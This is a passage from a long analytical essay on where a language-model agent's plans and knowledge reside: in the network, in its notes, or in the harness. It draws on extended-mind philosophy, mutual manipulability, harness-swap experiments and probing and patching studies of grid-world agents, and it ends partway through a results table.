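Another worry about Otto is that he has to perceive his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that this assumes the notebook is outside the system, which is what they deny. The contrast is weaker for a language model, because the network receives its notes, its earlier visible reasoning and the output of its tools in the same form, as tokens in the context. Excluding the notes because the network has to read them would therefore mean excluding its earlier visible reasoning too.

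Some engineers have turned the conditions into design goals. *Cognitive Workspace* (An, 2025) proposes a memory system that is constantly available, is easy to reach, keeps validated knowledge and lets the model trust what it stores. In a test on eight documents, the system reused stored material 58.6% of the time on average, compared with 0% for a standard retrieval system. The standard system keeps nothing between queries, so it could only score 0%. A reuse rate also can't show whether the stored material changed the answers.

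### Ships, robots and test suites

An also draws on Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams on naval ships. Some members take bearings on landmarks, and others record them and plot lines on a chart. The ship's position is roughly where the lines cross. Nobody needs to do the whole calculation in their head, because the crew, instruments and chart do it together. Researchers using Hutchins's approach, known as distributed cognition, start with a result, such as the ship's position, and work out which people and objects produced it. This lets them avoid the argument about what Otto believes.

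Analysing the whole system suits coding agents rather well. The network proposes edits and the test program finds the failures, so a researcher who wants to know why an agent arrived at one working patch rather than another needs to study both.

Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model suggests a different kind of whole-system view. A coding agent built on it would rerun the tests instead of trusting its notes about them as Otto trusts his notebook. This would make it less likely to act on an outdated note.

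But looking again only shows how things are now. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, agents need to predict the consequences of their actions, especially when they can't undo them. An agent can't delete the only copy of a database to find out what will happen. It needs a prediction, which could come from the weights, a simulator or a written warning, or it could try the deletion on a spare copy first.

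### The coupling objection

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to something with being partly made of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room's temperature changes, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, they say, a pencil doesn't think two plus two is four just because a mathematician is using it. The objection also applies to agents. Changing the notes file changes what the agent does, but so does changing the user's request, and few people would call the user part of the agent.

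Clark replies that a pencil, like a single neuron, doesn't think on its own but can still be part of a larger process that counts as thinking. Wheeler, discussing Clark's later book, describes the view as a claim that the physical mechanisms that realize cognition sometimes extend beyond skull and skin. The four conditions help to separate parts of the system from passing influences. The agent's own notes, which it consults every session, meet most of these conditions, while a web page it reads once does not.

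Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention. In a doctoral thesis on the extended mind, O'Regan argues that requiring this kind of meaning can't settle whether outside things are parts of the mind or merely help it to work, and that the debate has stagnated as a result. The requirement is even less useful for agents. It isn't obvious that the activations of a network trained on human text have meaning in their own right, and if they don't, the requirement excludes the network as well as the agent's notes.

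*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) collects responses to the original paper, including a chapter by Robert Rupert. Rupert argues that the mind is instead embedded, meaning that a person's thinking depends heavily on notebooks and other props but happens inside the person. He considers this theory more conservative and thinks it explains the same behaviour. He also points out that human memory has detailed patterns that notebooks lack. For example, learning one set of word pairs can make it harder to learn a new set that reuses the same words. Clark answers that Otto's notebook has to match Inga's memory only in how it guides action, and that a creature whose memory worked quite differently could still have beliefs.

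Rupert's point about detailed patterns matters more for agents than the general dispute does. Models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model may name a celebrity's parent from its weights but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models have no difficulty with this when the facts are in the context. What an agent can infer from a fact can therefore depend on whether the fact is stored in its weights or its notes. Someone who treats the two as interchangeable memories because both guide action will miss this difference.

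The parity principle can also be used to exclude things from the agent. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that we treat a person's own memory as an external resource, which the "real" inner processes search much as they search the environment. Clark and Chalmers reply that this makes the mind too small for most people's tastes, but taste is not much of a guide with a language model. Someone could accept parity and conclude that neither the notes nor the facts stored in the weights belong to the agent proper, and that only the computation that uses them does.

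For the date-parser agent, Clark and Rupert could run the same experiment on the notes file, expect the same result, and disagree only about what to call it. Some philosophers of science have tried to determine by experiment what counts as a part of a system, by intervening on both the part and the whole. This test is known as mutual manipulability.

### What an engineer can accept

An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) take from the extended mind tradition the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance. They explicitly do not adopt its stronger claims about what a mind is.

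Their review argues that agents become more reliable when developers move work out of the network and into lasting structures that people can inspect. Memory stores hold the state of a task, and documents called skills hold procedures for doing it. Protocols set the format of messages to tools and other agents, and the harness coordinates these parts. In one example, an agent has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and submit the result. Without these structures, the agent must keep the layout of the repository, the project's conventions and its own progress in one fragile prompt. With them, it can look up the conventions, and the harness can enforce the order of the steps.

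Zhou and colleagues base the argument on Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts, which are objects that help people think. A shopping list replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognizing it on a page, rather than enlarging the shopper's memory. If this is right, an agent with notes is solving a different problem from the same network without them. Switching off the notes to study the network "by itself" shows how it handles the harder problem, which may not be how it works in normal use.

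They also write that many of the largest gains in reliability come without changing the model. The household experiments only partly support this, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised success far more than improving the harness did.

An agent's behaviour depends on its stored text, so tests of the agent should include the notes it will have when it is in use. Anyone who wants to reproduce a decision later needs a copy of the context as well as the weights. An engineer, or Rupert, could accept all of this without accepting that the text is part of a mind.

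### A program in the memory

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives some mathematical support for the whole-system view. A language model that always gives the same output for the same input, and can read only a limited amount of text, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't perform some computations on inputs of unlimited length. Schuurmans showed that adding a memory the model can read and write removes this limit without changing the weights.

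The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule has the form

$$f(q, \sigma) = (\sigma', d, q')$$

When the machine is in state $q$ and reads the symbol $\sigma$, it writes $\sigma'$, moves one cell in direction $d$ and enters state $q'$. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. Schuurmans chose $U_{15,2}$, a very small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

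The network was Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and the memory was a dictionary that stored text under names, including the tape, the position of the head and a written prompt for each state. In every cycle, a short program fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the symbol under the head and sent the result to the network. The network output a line specifying what to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next. The program then stored these values and began the next cycle.

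Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42 and reads a 1. The rule is to write 1, move right and stay in state A. If cell 43 contains a 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state B, so the next prompt is the one for B. The network only has to get each of these answers right. The surrounding program only recognizes fixed patterns of text and does simple updates such as adding one to the position. Schuurmans restricted the program in this way so that nobody could attribute the machine's power to it alone.

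Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 with random sampling switched off, and the network produced the correct output for each. No other prompt can occur, so every step of the simulation is correct for as long as it runs, which completes the proof.

The tape can hold any program, such as one that plays chess or plans a delivery route, without changing what the network has to do. The context $c_t$ can take only 29 values, and the same context always produces the same activations, so at any moment the activations carry at most $\log_2 29 \approx 4.9$ bits of information about the contents of the tape. A probe could recover the current state and symbol from the activations, but not a delivery plan with a hundred stops. That plan would be in the memory, even though every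 step of the computation passed through the network.

This construction shows that a network can make every decision without containing the plan. It provides very little evidence about what trained agents do. A table with 29 rows could replace all 540 billion parameters, because the construction uses none of the network's knowledge of chess, roads or anything else. A normal coding agent needs such knowledge to interpret its notes.

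The construction was also hard to get working. Schuurmans wrote the prompts by hand and found that some other models failed on them. Even the chosen model couldn't reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so the prompts use only "if this, then that". Ordinary training doesn't push an agent to store its plans as the tape of a universal machine. Universality also assumes unlimited time and memory, and a real task might need an impractical number of calls to the model.

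Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider the earlier result weaker because it relied on an outside program to interpret the network's answers. They removed this interpreter and showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro can simulate the same universal machine by correctly applying 2,027 rules. The model reads the beginning of a long string of symbols, adds its output to the end and moves along by one symbol. They describe this as universal computation by an unaided language model. But the string can be much longer than the context window, so something has to store the part that the model can't see. Even without the outside interpreter, the program that the machine runs can still be in text outside the network.

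### Hanabi and the unit of analysis

Evidence about agents that people build is less clear. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether researchers should study the model, the system or the system in its environment, and point out that an ability missing from a bare model may appear once it has a harness. Their main example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players have to give each other hints, so a good move depends on working out what a partner knows and intends.

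In a benchmark by Agashe and colleagues, agents based on GPT-4-turbo, an older model, made fatal errors in every Hanabi game when they only chose their moves. When the researchers added steps in which the model reasoned about its partner's beliefs and checked its proposed move, the best agent reached about half the maximum score. Specialized programs trained on the game came close to a perfect score.

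Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the measured ability belonged partly to the agent's framework. This is fair as a claim about performance. A test of the bare model would have predicted total failure, and a test of the full agent would have predicted mediocre play. But each added step was another call to the same network. The harness controlled when the network was asked about the partner's beliefs, and the network still had to work out the answer. The extra steps also added computation to each move, which might account for some of the gain.

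The Hanabi results show that the network didn't reliably use an ability it had until the harness prompted it, not that knowledge of the partner was stored outside the network. A researcher could have found signs of that ability in the activations and still misjudged how the agent would play.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that if an agent keeps a map, a notes file or a simulation program and consults it when necessary, its world model is a property of the system, and one that people can inspect. This fits an agent that regularly consults its map, though they add that agents still have trouble tracking spatial situations over long tasks.

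Their summary of the research lists only a few behavioural studies of world models in agents, and none that examined activations or intervened on them while an agent was working. As an exception, Silva and colleagues trained probes on coding agents, but they probed only the network, and nobody edited what the probes found.

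## The case for deciding location by intervention

Someone who takes the third position would want to edit the activations that Silva and colleagues probed, and see what the coding agent did, before deciding where it keeps the information. On this view, researchers have to ask separately for each plan or other piece of information whether it is in the network or in the whole system. They find out by changing one part and checking whether a particular behaviour changes.

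### Mutual manipulability

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brains. In the 1960s, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues vibrated the skin of awake monkeys and found neurons in the touch area of the cortex that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, another team trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses sent to those neurons. The monkeys did the task as well as before. This showed that the neurons' activity affects the monkeys' judgments, which the earlier recordings had not shown.

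The philosopher Carl Craver turned this pair of experiments into a criterion, mutual manipulability. Let $\phi$ be what a part does and $\psi$ what the whole system does. The part is a component of the mechanism behind $\psi$ if both of these hold:

$$\text{set } \phi = \phi_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \psi = f(\phi_1) \qquad \text{(bottom-up)}$$
$$\text{set } \psi = \psi_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi = g(\psi_1) \qquad \text{(top-down)}$$

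In practice, a top-down experiment gives the system a task and monitors the part.

Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, applied the criterion to the dispute about Otto's notebook. The criterion is appealing because it doesn't require prior agreement on what counts as thinking. It also separates components from conditions that merely have to be present. Doubling or halving gravity makes people reach less accurately, but reaching for a cup doesn't change gravity, so Kaplan classes gravity as a background condition. Blood flow fails the criterion in the opposite direction. Activity in a part of the brain raises blood flow there, but only after a short delay, so blocking that rise shouldn't affect the activity that caused it.

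Kaplan uses two animals to distinguish parts of a mechanism from its background. A gecko's grip depends on the wall it climbs, but gripping doesn't change the wall, so the wall is background. A bluefin tuna makes small vortices with its tail and gains speed from them, so they are part of its swimming mechanism. Kaplan treats Otto's notebook like the vortices, as part of the mechanism, because Otto rewrites it as he uses it. He calls this result provisional because it rests on a thought experiment.

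With a coding agent, an engineer can run the experiment. These are the results to expect for the date-parser agent:

| Part | Does changing it change what the agent does? | Does putting the agent to work change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Yes, if the agent relies on it | Yes |
| Read-only instructions file | Yes | No |
| `dates.py` | Yes | Yes |
| Network's activations | Yes, for some of them | Yes |
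| Network's weights | Yes | No |

The notes file passes the mutual manipulability test, as Otto's notebook did. But `dates.py`, the program the agent is repairing, also passes, and the weights fail because they stay fixed during a task. Kaplan says explicitly that mutual manipulability is only a sufficient condition, so he could reply that a part that fails might still be a component. By that reasoning, though, the gecko's wall might be a component too, and he excludes it because it fails the top-down test.

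### Too much of the environment

The result for `dates.py` is a case of what critics of the extended mind call "cognitive bloat". Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe the worry that once the skin and skull no longer mark the boundary, a cognitive system may expand to include everything that affects it. Kaplan offered his criterion as a remedy. It excludes gravity, but it is less effective at excluding things that an agent both reads and changes, which include most of the files a coding agent works on. A user who answers the agent's questions would also meet the criterion.

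In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel calls this kind of problem "trivial extendedness" and concludes that the criterion alone isn't enough to determine whether cognition extends beyond the brain. One could also require a component to be a physical part of the whole system, as Craver's original account does. That would exclude the user only if we had already decided where the agent ends, but whether the agent includes the notes file is what we were trying to decide.

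### Intervening on a whole

*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, by Baumgartner and Gebharter, raises a more technical objection. Craver relies on James Woodward's theory of causation. Under that theory, an intervention used to test one thing's effect on another must affect the second only by changing the first. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell what produced the change in the second.

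Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. The folding consists of events in its cells, which release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. The plant can't move differently unless something in those cells is different, so anything that causes the movement also changes at least one of the parts. Most philosophers in this debate hold that a whole doesn't cause what its own parts do, because the two happen together and one is made of the other. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a path that doesn't go through the folding, which breaks Woodward's rule. So must any other way of making the plant move. If top-down tests must follow the rule, no part can pass one, and the criterion implies that mechanisms have no components.

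One way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter prefer to loosen the definition of an intervention so that it may also affect the parts directly, and to add that a cause must at least sometimes change before its effect. This removes the contradiction but weakens the evidence. If every touch affects both the plant and its cells, the two would change together even if neither were made of the other. They therefore argue that if researchers try many ways of moving the plant and never find one that leaves all the cells unchanged, the best explanation is that the cells' activity makes up the movement. Because this inference rests on repeated failure, a later experiment could overturn it. Craver has since acknowledged problems with the criterion and returned to it with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual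 Manipulability Revisited*.

The objection matters little for experiments on agents if researchers drop the top-down half of the test. Editing a notes file and recording which command the agent runs five minutes later is an ordinary test of cause and effect between separate events. It can show that the command depends on the file, but not that the file is part of the agent.

### A swap test

In an invented example, an agent drives a delivery van to a depot by route 1 or route 2. Two networks, A and B, can each run in the same harness with either plan file X, which recommends route 1, or plan file Y, which recommends route 2. An experimenter runs every pairing of network and file many times and records how often the van takes route 1.

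| | File X | File Y | Difference between files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Network B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Difference between networks | 0.1 | 0.1 | |

The average effect of each swap is

$$\text{file: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9-0.2)+(0.8-0.1)\big]=0.7$$
$$\text{network: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9-0.8)+(0.2-0.1)\big]=0.1$$

The two effects are additive. Starting from network B with file Y, at 0.1, changing to file X adds 0.7 and changing to network A adds 0.1, which gives the observed 0.9. So it is fair to say that the choice of route came mostly from the file.

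But the 0.1 only measures how much A differs from B, so it doesn't mean that the agent hardly needs a network. If an untrained network replaced B, the file would have no effect in that row. The experimenter also needs enough runs to detect the network's effect. With ten runs per pairing, the standard error of each average effect is about 0.11, which is too large to detect it. A hundred runs per pairing would reduce the error to about 0.035.

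Now suppose file X contains "left" and file Y contains "right". Network A was trained on maps with north at the top, and network B on maps with south at the top, so they interpret the words in opposite ways.

| | File X | File Y | Difference between files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Difference between networks | 0.8 | −0.8 | |

Both average effects are now exactly zero, although swapping either the file or the network alone nearly always changes the route. The effect comes entirely from the combination of the two, which statisticians call an interaction. We therefore can't locate the plan here by dividing it into separate contributions from the file and the network.

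We can still locate the plan if we hold the network fixed. With network A installed, changing the file from Y to X raises the chance of route 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, so a company that uses only network A can treat the file as the plan, at least until it upgrades to network B.

### Swapping networks and harnesses

Researchers have begun to do this arithmetic with real agents, though they usually swap whole harnesses and measure success at tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits an agent's score into effects of the network and the harness, their interaction, and variation between repeated runs:

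$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + (\alpha\beta)_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $m$ the network, $h$ the harness and $r$ the run. The interaction term $(\alpha\beta)_{mh}$ is zero in the first van example, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_h$ are zero in the second.

The measured effect of changing the network or the harness depends heavily on which ones researchers compare. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) paired three networks with three harnesses on long coding tasks, and changing the network moved scores by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that scores on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark varied by 16.8 points across twelve networks in one harness, but by only 4.9 points across five harnesses with one network. These results needn't conflict, because twelve networks can easily differ more than three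 do. Neither comparison measures how important networks are in general.

Interactions between the network and the harness are common. In the three-by-three comparison, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two networks in six of nine cases, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found such reversals. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a result that networks fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories can lose 29 points when run in another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes that many leaderboards hold either the network or the harness fixed, so they can't detect an interaction.

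Whether weaker networks are more sensitive to the choice of harness may depend on how strictly their work is marked. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten networks in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. By one measure of success, weaker networks' scores varied much more across harnesses, with a correlation of −0.73 between a network's average score and its spread. When only full marks counted as success, the correlation was +0.16.

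### AgentSpec

A harness has many parts, and swapping all of them at once doesn't show which one mattered. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) divided the agent into modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. Each module takes and returns information in a fixed format, so they could replace one and leave the others alone. They tested combinations of modules in four simulated environments and studied DeliveryBench most closely. In DeliveryBench, the agent is a courier who chooses orders, charges a scooter and tries to deliver food on time, and its score is profit per hour.

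The table gives their results for three networks with six kinds of memory. The reasoning module is ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and there is no reflection module. "Base" memory keeps recent steps in the context. The others store or summarize experience in more elaborate ways.

| Memory | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-flash | Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.39 | 31.53 | 26.97 |
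| ChatDB | 40.92 | 10.96 | 17.63 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 53.17 | 28.62 | 36.83 |
| SimpleMem | 33.98 | 30.38 | 20.25 |
| MemoryBank | 44.47 | 22.75 | 26.69 |
| OpenClaw | 55.19 | 22.84 | 19.56 |

With Base memory, GPT-5 and Gemini earn almost the same profit. Switching to OpenClaw raises GPT-5's profit by 24.80 and lowers Gemini's by 8.69, so testing OpenClaw with only one of these models would not show whether it helps or hurts the other.

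We can use Chen and colleagues' figures to split the variation into shares, though they don't do so themselves. Across these 18 results, differences between networks account for about 57% of the variation, differences between memories for 18%, and interaction and noise together for the remaining 25%. If we keep only GPT-5 and Gemini with Base and OpenClaw, the shares become 41%, 11% and 48%. The shares therefore depend on which agents are included.

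It is also hard to tell how much of the last share is noise. The delivery figures are averages over three runs, with no measure of spread, and Chen and colleagues say they couldn't repeat every combination. The results from the other environments are even coarser. The paper uses ten episodes from RoboTHOR, a navigation test, so one success changes the score by ten percentage points.

Even perfect figures would not completely separate the network from the harness. Several memory modules, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, use a language model to decide what to store. If the agent's own network does this, replacing that network also changes the notes. The column headings also combine the network with its thinking mode. With Base memory, Qwen3.5-397B earned 26.97 in thinking mode and 9.49 with thinking switched off, though the weights are the same. Part of what looks like the network's contribution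 may therefore come from its scratchpad.

The bigger limitation for locating a plan is that AgentSpec swaps the rules for writing and retrieving memories, while the van example swaps the contents of a file. Higher profits with MemoryBank show that its way of keeping notes is useful, but they don't show that any particular note controlled a decision.

One of their case studies comes close to showing this. After its first delivery, an agent with MemoryBank had 12% of its scooter battery left. Its memory contained a warning, drawn from an earlier trip, against finishing deliveries at 15% or less. The agent looked at the available orders, rode to a charging station 46 metres away and charged to 60% before accepting another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the memory, and compare it with an earlier decision in which the agent accepted an order without considering the battery. But the battery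 was at 50% then, and in the later case the agent could see the low charge and the nearby station without the memory. A cleaner test would restart the agent from the same moment with the warning changed from 15% to 5%, and see whether it still went to charge.

### What interventions can miss

Suppose the agent still goes to charge. As with the date-parser agent's notes, this wouldn't show that it ignored the warning, because it may have had another route to the same decision. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that such experiments can miss causes, and backup routes are an important reason. If an agent charges whenever either its notes or the battery display suggests it should, changing one alone has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that mutual manipulability assumes researchers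 have already cancelled out such compensation.

Changing the sources separately and together works for two or three sources, but ten possible sources, each with an original and an altered version, give 1,024 combinations. Networks also compensate internally for changes. In Othello-GPT, for example, later layers partly undid an edit.

Timing can also hide an effect. Once the harness has loaded a plan file into the context, editing the copy on disk won't change what the agent does until it reads the file again, even if it is following the plan word for word. To test the plan properly, an experimenter would have to edit every copy, including any summary the network has written in its scratchpad.

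An intervention can also have an effect unrelated to what it was meant to test. If an experimenter fills a plan file with random characters and the agent fails, the file might have held the plan, or the strange text might have disrupted the network. The same problem arises inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cautions that breaking a behaviour by pushing a network outside its usual range reveals little about the circuit responsible. It favours replacing activations with ones from other normal inputs, which disturbs the network less. Even then, the resulting combination of activations may never occur naturally, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses.

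AgentSpec suggests that ordinary changes to a harness can be unfamiliar enough to a network to affect its performance. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on deliveries by reinforcement learning. Before training, replacing Base memory with MemoryBank raised its profit from 0.00 to 2.90. After training without a memory module, the same swap lowered profit from 5.62 to 4.03. When they instead trained the network to summarize its history every eight actions, MemoryBank helped again, raising profit from 5.83 to 7.07. These differences are small and could partly be noise. Chen and colleagues think training without a memory module accustomed the network to one format, so added memory distracted it. If so, the drop shows that the network couldn't use the notes, even if they contained useful information.

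Replacing a part with a plausible alternative, and predicting in advance what the agent will do, can reveal more than removing the part. Otto would get lost without his notebook, but also without his glasses. If the notebook instead lists a wrong address, he goes to the wrong street, as Twin Otto did. That is much harder to explain unless he is using the entry. Researchers have tested agents this way by patching activations in networks that navigate grid worlds and by varying the plans that agents write.

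## Maps and action values found inside the network

A grid world is a small maze of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. Researchers can compute the best move from every square, which makes grid worlds useful for testing whether a network contains a map of its surroundings, whether it has computed which moves are good, and whether it uses either when it acts.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on grids with 7 to 15 cells a side. The grids ranged from empty rooms to mazes without loops. Every prompt contained the whole grid as text, with a symbol in each cell for a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. The model wrote brief reasoning and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

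The agent made fewer optimal moves on larger and denser grids, but did equally well on rotated or reflected grids. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the network learned from its training data that keys matter in games. A perfect map wouldn't have prevented this mistake, so researchers also need to study how the network evaluates its moves.

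### A blurred map

The probe predicts what is in a cell from the cell's coordinates and the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. A nonlinear probe got up to 75.7% of cells right on 11 by 11 grids, while a linear probe got 39.1%.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the grid nonlinearly. But this linear probe would have failed however the network encoded the grid. For each type of cell $c$, such as "wall" or "goal", it computes a score

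$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c$$

where $h$ is the activations, $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates, and the other symbols are learned numbers. The term $w_c \cdot h$ is the same for every cell of a grid. The activations can therefore make "goal" more likely everywhere at once, but they can't pick out one location. A fairer linear probe would have separate outputs for each cell.

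The decoded maps were imprecise. The nonlinear probe correctly labelled the goal cell 83–99% of the time and the agent's cell 72–100% of the time, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. Its top prediction averaged less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at recovering walls.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, while its next move became easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that its later predictions couldn't depend on its earlier ones. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with activations from before the reasoning, though accuracy was low in both cases. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right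 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but that is a very weak baseline because an agent crossing a room often repeats the same move.

They suggest that reasoning makes the network's activations represent less about the grid's layout and more about the next move. Another possibility is that the network has already written its conclusions in the scratchpad. It can use that text when it writes the action, so the few activations that the probe reads don't need to hold as much of the same information.

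### Does the agent follow the decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of direction towards the goal.

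Their other figures make this less convincing. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real one, depending on grid size. In the densest mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4% of them. Some matches will also be accidental. An open square often has two equally good moves out of four, so if the decoded goal is slightly out of place, a wrong move can easily look right on the decoded map.

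We would expect this result if the agent chose its moves mainly by rereading the grid in its prompt, and the probe recovered a rough copy of that grid. Testing whether the agent used the decoded map required an experiment that changed the map.

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching on the smallest grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal on both. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control, they patched between grids with the same best move, and the action stayed the same all 144 times, so patching had not simply disrupted the network.

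The successful patches are weaker evidence than they might seem. In a transformer, later tokens receive information about the grid only through the activations at the grid's own tokens, so replacing those activations at every layer is close to putting a different grid in the prompt. Replacing all the activations at the token just before the action is close to replacing the decision. Patching the end of the prompt, where the probe had found its map, was a more informative test, and it did not redirect the agent.

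Arghal and colleagues think the information may be spread across layers, so that a probe can read it at one layer but an experimenter can't change it there. Patching has worked better in other tasks. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, patching the middle layers reliably shifted a model's answers towards an altered path. The spatial information was also weak and specific to each type of problem, and probes explained at most about 40% of the variation.

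Several of the same researchers followed up on GPT-OSS-20B. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used one grid of 9 by 9 cells with a key and a locked door that the agent really did have to open. They wanted to measure how far the agent's move falls short of the best move given what a probe reads from its activations. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the probe assigns to each state $s$, $T(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, and $g$ an estimate of how much the agent values each state. The belief-action gap is

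$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The gap is zero if the agent takes the move with the highest expected value. After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, so the agent's moves became more consistent with what the probe could read. But the probe became much worse at finding the agent's exact position in states it hadn't been trained on, with accuracy falling from 34.8% to 13.1%.

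The measure depends on $g$, which Okcu and colleagues inferred from the agent's moves, with separate fits for before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing, so the large gap at that stage may partly reflect a poor estimate of what the agent values.

Their interventions don't have this problem. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model mostly favoured the move that belonged to the transplanted text, giving it a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original choice. Adding a vector associated with a particular action to the activations near the end of the reasoning produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. At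 that point they could accurately decode how settled the choice was, but not which move the model would make, so it isn't very surprising that small edits failed to select a move. Still, text changed this agent's decisions far more effectively than any activation edit they tried.

### Good moves that the agent doesn't choose

An agent could have an accurate map and still fail to work out that a particular move leads nowhere. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B for the value of each available action, meaning how good its consequences are likely to be.

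The agents often got stuck in loops. In a 5-by-5 grid where they could see only the four neighbouring cells, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in 12.6% of episodes and repeatedly moved back and forth in 81.2%. The larger Qwen model reached the goal in 58.1%.

To define the value of a move, Luo and colleagues took the part of the map that the agent had discovered so far and treated every unexplored cell as open. The value is

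$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, \text{goal})$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to and $d$ is the length of the shortest path from there. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict this value for all four moves. It also did well when a known obstacle forced a detour and straight-line reasoning would have picked the wrong move.

Their other environment was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Nobody can calculate the exact value of clicking on a product there, so they estimated it by letting each model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the final rewards. A linear probe then compared the activations for two products, taken from the prompt before the model chose, and predicted which click would turn out better.

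The table shows how often the agent's choice and the probe were right, as a percentage of the decisions tested.

| Agent | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 1.8 | 58.3 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 8.3 | 43.9 | 7.4 |
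| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 10.3 |

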